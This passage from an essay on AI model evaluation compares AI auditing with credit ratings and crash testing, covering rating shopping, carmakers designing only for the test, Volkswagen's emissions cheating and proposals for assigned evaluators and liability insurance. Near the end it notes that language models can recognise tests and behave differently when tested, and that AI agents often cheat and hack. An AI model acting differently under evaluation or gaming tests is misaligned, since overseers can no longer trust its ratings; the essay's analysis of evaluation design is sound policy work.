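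Competition can make evaluators less reliable. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied what happened as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and S&P. The older agencies' ratings went up and became worse at predicting defaults. Because issuers can take their business to whichever agency rates them highest, the agencies competed by rating more generously.

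Shopping around for an evaluator works even when every evaluator is honest, for the same statistical reason that entering several copies of a model on Arena works. If three evaluators make independent errors of the same typical size and the company publishes only the most favourable result, that result will on average be 0.85 standard deviations too favourable. Rival evaluators therefore help only if the company can't choose among them, or if all of them publish. Having more evaluators also creates more places from which secrets can leak. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

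The White House accord appears to leave each company free to choose and pay its own auditor, much as bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to certain issuers, but the final law only ordered a study, and the regulator never adopted the idea. A similar system for AI could have labs pay into a common fund and a public body assign their evaluators. The labs would still pay for the testing, but an evaluator would not lose its income by being strict. The public body would then become the obvious target for capture by the industry or the government.

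### Crash tests that insurers pay for

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which usually buys its test cars from dealers. Insurers pay for injuries and repairs, so they lose money if a rating is too generous. The institute found that in real frontal crashes, drivers of cars with its best rating in an older frontal test were 46 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars with the worst. Careful drivers may prefer highly rated cars, which could explain some of the difference.

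Carmakers have nevertheless designed for the test. In 2012 the institute introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Most of the first cars tested did badly, and manufacturers strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had the top rating for the driver's side. Only one would have earned the top rating for the passenger's side. Some makers had reinforced only the driver's side. The institute started to rate the passenger's side the following year.

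The first version of the test had made drivers safer, and the institute caught the trick because it varied its own test. Euro NCAP, a European body backed by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, updates its tests on a regular schedule. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none when Euro NCAP tested it again in 2017. Both ratings were correct by the standards of their year. The main drawback of replacing tests is that stars from different years mean different things.

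Whoever controls when a test changes can also abuse that power. Simeon Djankov made a sound change to Doing Business earlier than planned because it would hurt Azerbaijan. A date fixed years ahead would have prevented that, but such dates suit car tests better than AI tests. A car design stays on sale for years, while OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. An AI evaluator could replace a fixed share of its tasks every few months and test some models on both the old and new tasks, so that readers can tell how much of a change in score comes from the change in tasks.

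### How AI differs from bonds and cars

The crash testers' greatest advantage is that they can buy any car on the market without anyone's permission, and test the same car other people drive. An AI evaluator can buy access to a public model, but the systems that speed up a lab's own research are in use inside the company before anyone else can see them. A developer can also change a model after the test without changing its name.

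In the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, cars behaved differently during emissions tests because the company's engineers had written software to recognise the tests. Language models can come to recognise tests without anybody intending it, so even an honest developer may end up with a model that behaves differently when tested.

Bonds default and cars crash often enough for researchers to check old ratings against what happened. Becker and Milbourn found this way that credit ratings had become less accurate. Cheating and hacking by AI agents are now common enough for similar checks, but nobody can check a rating for catastrophic risk this way. An evaluator that rated this risk too leniently could keep a good reputation until a catastrophe happened.

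AI also has no group quite like the car insurers, who have to pay when a safety rating is wrong. Lawmakers could create one by making developers liable for damage and requiring them to insure against it. Insurers would then have reason to pay for strict tests for hacking, fraud or faulty medical advice. They would have much less reason to test for a catastrophe, because the losses could exceed what they could pay.
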